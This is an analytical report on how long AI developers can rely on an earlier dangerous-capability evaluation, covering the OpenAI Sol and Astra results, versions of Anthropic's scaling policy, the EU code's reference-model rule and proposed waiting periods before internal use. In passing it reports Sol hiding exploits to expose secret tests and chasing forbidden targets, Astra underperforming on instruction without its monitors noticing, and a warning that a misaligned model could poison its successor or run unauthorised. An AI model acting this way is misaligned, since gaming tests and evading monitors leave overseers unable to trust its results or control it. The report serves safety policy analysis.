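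### What Sol's rating could have supported

Before anyone tested Astra, the finding that Sol was below Critical was evidence about Sol when used with tools and budgets similar to those in the tests. It might reasonably have applied to a later Sol checkpoint whose graded scores had barely changed, but it was weak evidence about the next generation because Sol was not far below the Critical threshold. Besides succeeding on hard FrontierCyber tasks, Sol completed six of CyScenarioBench's ten scenarios at least once. The Hugging Face break-in also showed that OpenAI models other than Astra could already attack a real company's systems.

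OpenAI's older tests couldn't have measured very well how close a model was to Critical either. The company used a set of capture-the-flag exercises and the CVE-Bench benchmark to decide whether models were High, and it has since retired both because models were scoring close to the maximum.

Cheating makes Sol's results harder to interpret. METR (2026) found, for example, that Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. OpenAI later placed tempting but forbidden targets around some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A model that spends its attempts on forbidden shortcuts may score below its real ability at the assigned task, so part of Astra's apparent gain in skill could come from better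 behaviour. If so, Sol's scores understated its ability, and Sol's margin was even smaller than it looked.

OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for Sol may come from later versions of the model than the one it launched. It also changed ExploitBench's scoring slightly after publishing Sol's system card, which raised scores overall. The difference between Astra's ExploitBench score and the one in Sol's original card therefore reflects the scoring change as well as the change of model.

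Some negative results did carry over from Sol to Astra. Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's seven elite tasks, although seven failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. The results in biology are more informative. OpenAI has a separate Critical threshold for biological capabilities, and it uses several prediction tasks as indicators:

| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, best result | Indicative threshold |
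|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells will package successfully | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a protein's function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' cell receptors certain bat coronaviruses can use | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Two of the three scores hardly changed, and the third was still well below its threshold. If a developer had assumed that Astra would stay below Critical because Sol did, they would have been right about biology but wrong about hacking. The gain from one generation to the next, *g*, therefore differs between capabilities, and a safety margin that covers it in one domain may be far too small in another.

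The biology results also have a weakness, because OpenAI found that when instructed to underperform, Astra could do so without its monitors detecting it. That is not evidence that Astra held back on the biology tests. OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary and expects to change them.

### Did anyone expect it?

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models solved it the first time AISI tested them, so success rate on the range no longer separates GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. The range can still show that the later model is faster and cheaper.

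Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI warned then that upcoming models might reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High. Its models reached Critical about seven months later. The earlier warning gave readers reason to expect further rapid gains, but no date for the next threshold.

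Published trends had also underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend as well. Even the faster rate would have predicted only about a 40% increase in task length in the 67 days between METR's report on Sol and Astra's designation. That figure would not have settled whether Astra would be Critical, because the definition of Critical isn't expressed as a task length.

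General progress might have been a better warning sign. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* summarises AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of improvements in programming and autonomy. A developer who knows that its next model is much better at long software projects should therefore expect the model to be better at hacking too, even without training it for hacking. That would be a reason to test early, though the developer couldn't use it to predict whether the model would cross a particular threshold.

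### Testing during development

OpenAI discovered the change by testing Astra during development, 27 days before release. It acted on 7 August, when it could no longer make a convincing case that Astra wasn't Critical, although it took another 25 days to reach a firm conclusion. Waiting for proof would have left Astra under weaker controls for those weeks. The delay could have been even longer if OpenAI had relied on Sol's rating until a final check before release.

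OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its most important training runs, so some runs in which a model could use tools were not covered. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI therefore treats such a successor as dangerous enough to need monitoring without waiting for a new test result. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the models it covers.

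Testing in August protected the public release better than it protected OpenAI in the weeks before. In its announcements, OpenAI doesn't say when it had last tested an Astra checkpoint before then, or how long the model had been capable of such attacks. If the ability appeared in July, it could have gone unnoticed while staff were using the model or training it with access to tools.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation it used to train either model. The training section of the system card describes reinforcement learning in general terms and doesn't say whether Astra started from Sol's weights or from scratch. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a rule requiring new tests after a fixed increase in training computation would have caught the jump.

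## Company safety margins measured in compute and months

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test again for dangerous abilities after a fixed increase in effective compute or a fixed number of months, whichever came first. The policy is a voluntary commitment on catastrophic risks. Anthropic has since replaced these fixed intervals with judgement, partly because it could not work out how large its safety margin was.

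### A fourfold interval and a sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous biological materials. It placed its own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs that it could copy itself and operate on its own. Anthropic committed to strengthening its security before training such a model.

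Thorough tests take time, and a model in training may keep improving while evaluators work, so Anthropic might not know to stop until it had already reached level 3. It therefore designed its tests to give a positive result while a model was still short of the dangerous level. It aimed for a gap equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, which it called a safety buffer. It would run the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

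The interval limited how much a model could improve between tests, and the buffer was meant to ensure that this much improvement would not make it dangerous. Suppose the tests first give a positive result at effective compute *C*, which puts the dangerous level at 6*C*. In the worst case, evaluators test a model just below *C*, find nothing, and get a positive result when they test again just below 4*C*. They then have to finish their work before effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 (6/4) and the model becomes dangerous.

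The buffer also left little room for ability that the tests had missed. Increases in effective compute multiply, so the factor for growth times the factor for hidden ability has to stay below six. If effective compute grows fourfold between tests, hidden ability worth a factor of 1.5 uses up the rest of the buffer, even if the company reacts instantly. Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gains from common elicitation techniques, and most were 5 or more.

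Anthropic partly allowed for this by counting a model as level 3 if it could reach that level with the best known techniques, at less than 1% of the cost of training. But this rule protects the buffer only if evaluators use those techniques, and it can't cover techniques nobody has invented yet.

The policy also included plans in case the buffer failed. If a model turned out to have passed level 3 during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its executives would consider deleting them. If a released model proved more capable than its tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw a released model.

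### How long the intervals last

To convert these factors into months, a developer needs a growth rate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses an illustrative one, in which training computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold increase in effective compute a year. At that rate, a *k*-fold increase takes

months = 12 × ln(*k*) / ln(9)

If progress is twice as fast, a year brings two years' worth of growth, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Each interval then lasts half as long:

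| Increase in effective compute | Role in Anthropic's 2023 policy | At 9-fold growth a year | At 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Possible test interval at higher safety levels | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Fourfold | Test interval | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold | Safety buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

The factor of 1.5 that remains after a positive test lasts about 2.2 months at the slower rate and 1.1 months at the faster one. A month of testing would fit into either period, but only just into the second.

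On average, the three-month rule determined how often Anthropic tested. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, that rule would have required a test long before effective compute had quadrupled. The compute rule would have taken effect first only if growth had exceeded 256-fold a year.

Averages are misleading here because a developer's best model improves in jumps. Suppose a company tests a model that falls just short of a positive result, then trains a successor from scratch for 100 days with ten times as much effective compute. If compute accumulates evenly, the successor reaches four times its predecessor's total on day 40 and six times on day 60. Evaluators would have 20 days, rather than 2.2 months, to test the unfinished model and respond. Anthropic warned that such a model might perform worse than its compute suggests, for example because it has not yet gone through some of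 its fine-tuning. A compute interval is most useful during a run like this, when a three-month rule might not require any test until the model was nearly complete.

### Keeping the interval without the buffer

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold compute interval but extended the calendar limit from three months to six. It said that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods.

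Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer. It still considered a precise figure worth aiming for, but wrote that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large the buffer should be. To confirm that a test leaves a sixfold buffer, a developer has to predict how capable a model with six times the effective compute will be. Such forecasts have not worked well for specific dangerous abilities.

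At the same time, Anthropic published a review of how the first version had worked in practice. The company had finished its latest round of tests three days late. In one domain, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed minimal risk while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

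Anthropic also reported that some of the evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low. That may have been right for the models of 2024, if they were far enough below the thresholds. But room to reason and repeated attempts were two of the main sources of Project Naptime's large gains on hacking tests. Leaving out such techniques could use up a sixfold buffer by itself, so it is more worrying than a three-day delay.

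Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the revised rule in detail. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this description if either of two things was true:

- its performance on automated tests in risk-relevant domains had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute
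- six months' worth of better fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated since the last assessment

If neither was true, Anthropic considered no further testing necessary. In effect, a negative result carried over to new checkpoints and successors until one was notably more capable or the six months had passed. The executive in charge of the policy could still order a comprehensive assessment earlier.

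Anthropic always compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed, so small improvements added up. If each of three successive models had 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before, the second would have 2.9 times the effective compute of the assessed model and the third 4.9 times. The third would need a full assessment, although no single step came close to the fourfold threshold.

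In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that its models were unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in techniques available to outsiders. It tried to allow for what people might do with a stolen or fine-tuned model in the months after the test, but acknowledged that this was very hard to estimate. It also had to forecast how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round. These forecasts replaced the buffer, since they were the only part of the assessment that covered future growth. They were informal, and Anthropic hoped to make them reliable enough to inform judgements about risk.

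One provision linked the interval to the size of the margin. If a model was only just below a threshold, the executive in charge could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. This makes sense, because an increase that is harmless for a model far below the threshold may be far too much for one close to it. But the limit was optional, and without a number for the buffer, outsiders could not tell when a model was close enough to need the limit.

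Anthropic treated positive results much more strictly than negative ones. Once a model required level 3 security, the company would not continue training any other model with "comparable or greater capabilities" until that security was in place. It defined comparable as one times the effective compute, so a positive result applied to any model with at least as much effective compute, while a negative result could carry over to a model with nearly four times as much. This difference is reasonable when the interval is well inside the safety margin, but Anthropic no longer had a figure to show that it was.

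The six-month limit treated slow and rapid progress alike, because Anthropic had no metric for the effect of better elicitation and counted months instead. DeepSeek, for example, went from V3 to R1 in one month using the same pre-trained model, so neither a six-month limit nor a measure of pre-training would have required a new test. Anthropic's rule might have required one if staff had applied the performance test to the finished model, but the company said it planned to track effective compute during pre-training.

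### From "notably" to "significantly" more capable

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which is one of its thresholds for AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised to publish a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

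Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old policy. The company has since revised it four times. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, appears to be the latest.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much improvement requires a new assessment | Fourfold increase in effective compute | Fourfold increase in effective compute, measured on risk-relevant tests | Model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed |
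| Time limit | Three months | Six months of elicitation gains | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Required distance from the threshold | Sixfold increase in effective compute | "Sufficiently" far, with no number | No general distance |

A Risk Report describes the dangers of all the models Anthropic has released, and of some that it uses only internally, and the safeguards against those dangers. Between these reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of judging that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models do. The policy doesn't define "significantly" or set a deadline for making that judgement.

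Anthropic also changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A precise margin matters less now because crossing a threshold no longer automatically leads to a pause.

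The new policy covers more than the old one. A Risk Report considers safeguards and a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and every released model must appear in the next report even if it is no more capable than its predecessor. Six months may pass between reports, and each may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a model can go about seven months at most without a published analysis. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute would increase 3.6-fold in that time, slightly less than the old test interval. At 81-fold growth, it would increase 13-fold, more than twice the old buffer.

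Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, with a justification for each grouping. For example, the misalignment analysis in its August *Risk Report* (2026) runs to about 60 pages and concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, while other models get a section of about one page. Extending a conclusion from the strongest models to weaker ones is fairly safe for abilities, though a weaker model could still have worse tendencies. The analysis also uses experience with earlier Anthropic models as evidence that the covered ones are unlikely to be severely misaligned. This is riskier because it extends conclusions from older models to newer ones. One limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

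The jumps in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra were in hacking, but none of the four capability thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy is specifically about hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by misaligned models, and one concerns automated research. Version 2.2 had no formal threshold for hacking either, although Anthropic had promised to keep assessing it. The company could still judge that much better hacking made a model significantly more capable overall, but it has not said how large a safety margin it would want below dangerous hacking ability.

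### A threshold for the pace of progress

The length of these intervals depends on the rate of progress, and Anthropic has a threshold for that too. It would reach the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or if it came to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.

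For the second route, Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

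Anthropic has found the definition hard to settle. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI makes research much faster but overall progress stays constant or slows because of other constraints. It said the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems.

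The cause of the acceleration doesn't affect how long a test result stays valid. A company that doubled its rate of progress purely by buying more chips would not meet the threshold, but its safety margins would run out just as quickly. The threshold is therefore an incomplete guide to when tests need to become more frequent.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for selling its shares to the public. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the wording had changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this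 had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that Anthropic does not think the model has met the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's assessment covers a single model, while the other statement is about where the company's research is heading.

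Relying on expectations lets a company act earlier, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is already finished. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company that waited for clear proof could easily act too late.

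This use of forecasting is also more cautious than an inability argument, which would predict that a threshold won't be reached. Anthropic used the forecast to conclude that it had already met a threshold, so if the forecast is wrong, the company will only have prepared too early.

But outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that the filing gives no details of it, such as the models it covers or the size and timing of the expected speed-up. METR could not publish the company's forecasts for future models either, because Anthropic had redacted them.

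The consequences of meeting the threshold are also unclear. Anthropic's plans for this stage include ambitious security projects and an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development and use AI to look for threats, including from employees and AI systems. The policy also requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold but no current model has, this requirement might not apply yet. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Risk Reports are still due every three to six months, even though each interval may now contain twice as much progress.

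### Should the margin be a number?

A numerical limit lets people check whether a company has broken its own rule. Without a deadline, Anthropic could not have reported that its tests were three days late in 2024. Under version 3.4 of its policy, an outsider who thought a new model needed an off-cycle analysis could dispute Anthropic's judgement but could not show that the company had broken the policy. A fixed interval also requires tests at inconvenient times, such as just before a release, when staff may be inclined to decide that a new model is much like the old one.

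If Anthropic's account is right, the fixed rule did some harm, because its teams rushed to meet the three-month deadline and rushed tests are more likely to miss abilities. A company with limited staff may do better with one thorough test every six months than with two superficial ones. That would justify a longer interval or more evaluators, but not giving up fixed intervals altogether.

Effective compute is a more serious problem because it combines many abilities into one figure. Any single measure of the distance between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, for example, would have been too low for hacking, too high for biology, or both. In 2023, Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through general measures such as loss on a test set. By 2025, it planned to use data closer to the dangerous abilities, including coding and science, and still called the method an open research question.

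Effective compute does not capture gains made at run time, even though a larger token budget can turn failures into successes. Under version 2.2, only the six-month limit or a decision by the executive in charge would have led to a new assessment after such gains.

People using their judgement can take all of this into account. If a new scaffold doubles a model's hacking scores, they can call for a new assessment without first converting the gain into training computation. But the people making these judgements work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic acknowledges that organisations may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate.

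Version 2.2 combined fixed limits and judgement better. The executive in charge could order an extra assessment but could not skip one that the limits required. In version 3.4, any off-cycle analysis depends on the same judgement. A developer could keep the broader Risk Reports and restore fixed limits as a minimum, with separate limits for each dangerous ability. For hacking, it could require a new assessment when step scores on a cyber range, measured with a stated token budget, rise by a set amount. Such a limit would still be partly arbitrary, but it would measure the ability in question, and outsiders could check whether the company had kept to it.

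The time limit would also have to change with the rate of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months. At 81-fold growth, a company would have to test every three months to keep the increase between tests the same. Anthropic gave up that schedule in 2024 because its teams could not do the work properly.

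## Rules on reusing an earlier assessment: the EU code of practice and proposed waiting periods

Anthropic could change its own test intervals at any time. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets conditions for reusing an assessment that are intended for every leading developer. The code is voluntary, as the research centre CSET explains, and is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

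Before a company that has signed the code puts such a model on the EU market, it must identify the serious risks the model could create, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. The company must always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these risks. If a risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. It doesn't have to repeat parts of the model's previous assessments that are "still appropriate". The code has a more detailed rule for reusing conclusions from the assessment of a different model.

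### The reference-model rule

The rule compares a new model with a "safe reference model". To serve as a reference for a particular risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. Companies automatically meet this condition for models they developed themselves.
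- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference if it meets three more:

- The company has looked for risks and does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- On relevant, state-of-the-art, "light-weight" benchmarks, all of the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
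- No known difference between the models, such as in architecture, capabilities, tools or safeguards, could reasonably be foreseen to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The company must also leave a wide enough margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference.

These conditions apply to each risk separately, which suits models like GPT-6 Astra, which scored about the same as its predecessor on biology but was much better at hacking. In these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a company can apply the rule to a later version of the same model as well as to a successor.

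A safe reference model may still be capable of harm. Its risks may be acceptable only because of its safeguards, in which case the new model needs safeguards that work at least as well. The earlier assessment then supports a conclusion about the model and its safeguards together, not an argument that the model is incapable of harm.

Requiring *all* the scores to be no higher is a strict condition. If two models are equally capable and the company runs five independent benchmarks, chance alone will put the new model ahead on at least one of them about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵, ignoring ties). Equally capable models will therefore usually qualify only because of the allowance for error and minor gains, and the code does not quantify either. The rule is much easier to apply to a clearly weaker model.

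The code also sets no limit on how long a chain of comparisons can be. A similarly safe model still goes through an assessment, with some parts reduced, and nothing in the definitions expressly prevents it from becoming the next reference. If each of five successive models gained two percentage points, and the company considered each gain minor, the fifth would score ten points above the only model that had been fully assessed. Anthropic's earlier policy avoided this problem by comparing each new model with the last one that had been fully assessed.

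### What the company can skip

| Duty | For a "similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model for each risk, if the company can find qualified ones | Not required |
| Give independent evaluators free access to the model after release | Not required |
| Send the AI Office an updated report every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable on the market | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified |
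| Publish a summary of the report, where needed to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |

Under the rule, the company must still run its own evaluations before releasing a model, and it must send the AI Office a report explaining how both models meet the conditions.

The exemption from outside evaluation is probably the most important of the four. It saves money and time on small models that pose little risk, and qualified evaluators are scarce. But the company chooses the benchmarks, runs them and decides that the new model is similar enough. That decision excludes the outside evaluators, who are the people most likely to find a mistake in it. The AI Office can read the company's reasoning, but that is a weaker check than a second set of tests.

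A reference model can also lose its status, for example if a new scaffold reveals a dangerous ability that the original tests missed. For each model that relied on it, the company then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete all the work it skipped. Six months is a long time at the current pace of progress. The code separately requires a company to update a model's report within a reasonable time once it has grounds to think the safety justification no longer holds, so a company shouldn't use the six months as an excuse to ignore a known danger.

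### An invented example

Suppose a company has fully assessed model A for hacking risk and found the risk acceptable. It offers A only through its own servers, where it monitors use. It then makes model B by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. It also trains A further on long programming projects and calls the result model C. These are the benchmark scores:

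| Benchmark | A (reference) | B (distilled) | C (further trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in source code | 62% | 41% | 62% |
| Working out how a program functions | 55% | 38% | 54% |
| Short attacks on a simulated network | 40% | 19% | 52% |

B qualifies if the company runs it on the same servers with the same safeguards and foresees no new way to misuse it. C does not qualify because it scores 12 points higher on network attacks, even though its scores on the other two benchmarks are unchanged. C could still qualify for the biological weapons risk if its biology scores haven't risen.

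If the company had left out the network benchmark, C would have met the condition on scores. The condition on known differences should still have prevented the company from reusing the earlier assessment, since it knew how it had trained C and had reason to expect that better programming skills would make C better at hacking. But applying that condition depends on the company's judgement of what it could "reasonably" foresee.

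B might also fail if the company published B's weights. The code lists a model's release strategy, and how easily people can remove its guardrails, among the sources of risk. Anyone could fine-tune the published model and use it without monitoring. The company would have to argue that B is acceptable under those conditions, and B's lower scores alone would not show that.

### The required safety margin and lighter tests

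The code requires a safety margin whenever a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, not only when it compares two models. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the sources of risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment"
- errors in the assessment, such as abilities the evaluators failed to draw out, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been in the past
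- safeguards that fail or that people get around

The code covers missed abilities (*e*) and later improvements (*g*), the two quantities in the inequality *s* + *e* + *g* < *T* that a developer can only estimate. It also requires a measurable version of *T*. For each of the four listed risks, the developer must define tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

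The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't say how large it should be. A company's past forecasting errors could help show whether its margin is appropriate. If its last three forecasts were each about ten percentage points too low, a margin of five would be hard to defend. The company must explain its margin to the AI Office and list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding. It must also describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. Together these amount to an estimate of how long the result will last, which regulators can later compare with what happened.

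Between full assessments, the company must run lighter tests at "trigger points" that it sets in advance. It can define these by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, run-time computation, or the tools and permissions available to the model. Anthropic's old policy used training computation and elapsed months. The code's broader list can also cover gains made without changing the weights. The lighter tests can be automatic and needn't meet the code's standards for a full evaluation, but their results may require the company to investigate further or begin a full assessment.

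The code sets no minimum frequency for these tests. The company has to justify its trigger points, but two companies with similar models could choose very different ones. However, a company must finish a new assessment before it releases a change that materially affects a model's capabilities, such as further post-training or a larger run-time budget.

### When general scores stay level

The code's comparison resembles the Frontier Model Forum's relative capability assessment, in which a model that scores below an already assessed one usually needs no further tests. If the new model scores higher, the developer decides whether to run more demanding tests based on how close the model may be to a threshold and how well the benchmarks predict real-world risk. The more demanding tests might examine a particular skill that novices have so far lacked and would need to cause harm, or simulate most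 of an attack.

For the comparison, developers look for benchmarks that correlate with a wide range of abilities and that the best models have not saturated. The Frontier Model Forum mentions general exams such as MMLU, the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research. Developers should prompt both models the same way, compare them at similar stages of development, and check whether a low score reflects a refusal or deliberate underperformance. They may start with a sample of the questions and run the rest only if the results approach an area of concern.

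The method can miss a dangerous skill that improves while general ability stays the same. Suppose a general benchmark has 500 questions, ten of which need the dangerous skill. The old model gets 70% of all the questions right but only one of those ten. The new model gets eight of the ten right and does as well as before on the rest, so its overall score rises from 70% to 71.4%. The usual 95% margin of error for the difference is nearly six points, so a developer who looked only at the totals could not tell this rise from chance. On a separate 100-question test of the skill, the score would rise from about 10% to about 80%.

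A model's dangerous skills sometimes improve without a matching rise in its general scores. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology to raise one set of dangerous skills without making the model better at everything. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that domain experts look for cases where general scores could miss a narrow improvement. It also recommends separate assessment for new kinds of ability, such as operating a computer, even when a model scores lower than its predecessor on traditional benchmarks.

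The EU rule addresses part of this. It calls for benchmarks relevant to the particular risk, so ten important questions are less likely to be obscured by 490 others. A developer who had deliberately trained the model in the dangerous skill would also know of a difference that could increase the risk.

An unintended improvement is harder to catch, because the rule's last condition covers only known or foreseeable differences. The benchmarks may not detect it either. Light benchmarks take few resources to run partly because their tasks are short, and AISI found that newer models gained more than older ones from large token budgets. Two models could therefore score the same on short tasks and differ greatly on an attack that takes 50 million tokens.

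Developers should therefore add at least one demanding test of each dangerous skill when they train a frontier model further, even if none of its general scores have changed.

### A fixed wait before internal use

Several proposals from November 2026 would instead make companies wait before using a new model internally, so that evaluators have time to test the model itself. On 11 November, the forum user annawang (2026) suggested in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that companies test every new frontier model for a minimum period before using it internally. The wait might start at 10 days and increase to 90, since some problems, such as those involving long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to appear.

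The proposal leaves open when the waiting period starts. It could start with the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the company ends up using. Suppose the wait is 30 days, and a company starts testing a checkpoint on 1 March and finishes training on 31 March. If the final checkpoint needs its own wait, staff can start using it on 30 April. If the 1 March checkpoint counts as sufficiently similar, they can use the final one on the day training ends, although all the testing was on a version with a month less training.

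The second option is only as strong as the evidence that the two checkpoints are similar, and the Frontier Model Forum says current techniques can't yet reliably provide that evidence.

The version that annawang prefers avoids the question. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights, and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. Further training changes the hash, so a later checkpoint needs its own wait. The company could keep training in the meantime. If it filed a new checkpoint every 10 days and the wait was 30 days, its staff would always work with a version 30 to 40 days old.

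The proposal lets the company keep training while it waits, partly because requiring a pause would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The auditor can also approve early use of a named checkpoint in an emergency, for example if a harmful model is already causing damage and the new one could counter it.

The rule still requires some judgement about similarity, because it covers a family of models only once one of its checkpoints is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. This keeps the rule from applying to every minor model, and small gains can't accumulate unnoticed because the comparison model stays the same until another completes its wait. But a model that was much better only at hacking might not count as substantially more capable overall, a weakness the proposal shares with comparisons of general scores.

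### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation with a narrower waiting period (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not be used to help improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend this substantially. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building one successor after another without human understanding. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

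Amodei's rule restricts one use of the new model during the waiting period and lets staff use it for other work, while annawang's would restrict all internal use except safety testing. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model inside a company might poison its successor's training or start running without authorisation. Amodei's rule would mainly delay the poisoning, while annawang's would delay both dangers.

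A 14-day or 60-day wait would leave time for testing, though 14 days isn't much. The EU code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and 14 calendar days contain only 10. OpenAI at first couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and reached a firm conclusion 25 days later. A 60-day wait, with about 43 working days, would have been long enough for both.

Most of the published objections are that the wait is too short to slow AI development much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer inadequate. Two groups of forecasters estimated the delay using versions of the same model of AI progress, from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent confirmation:

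| Waiting period | Forecasters | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 days | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

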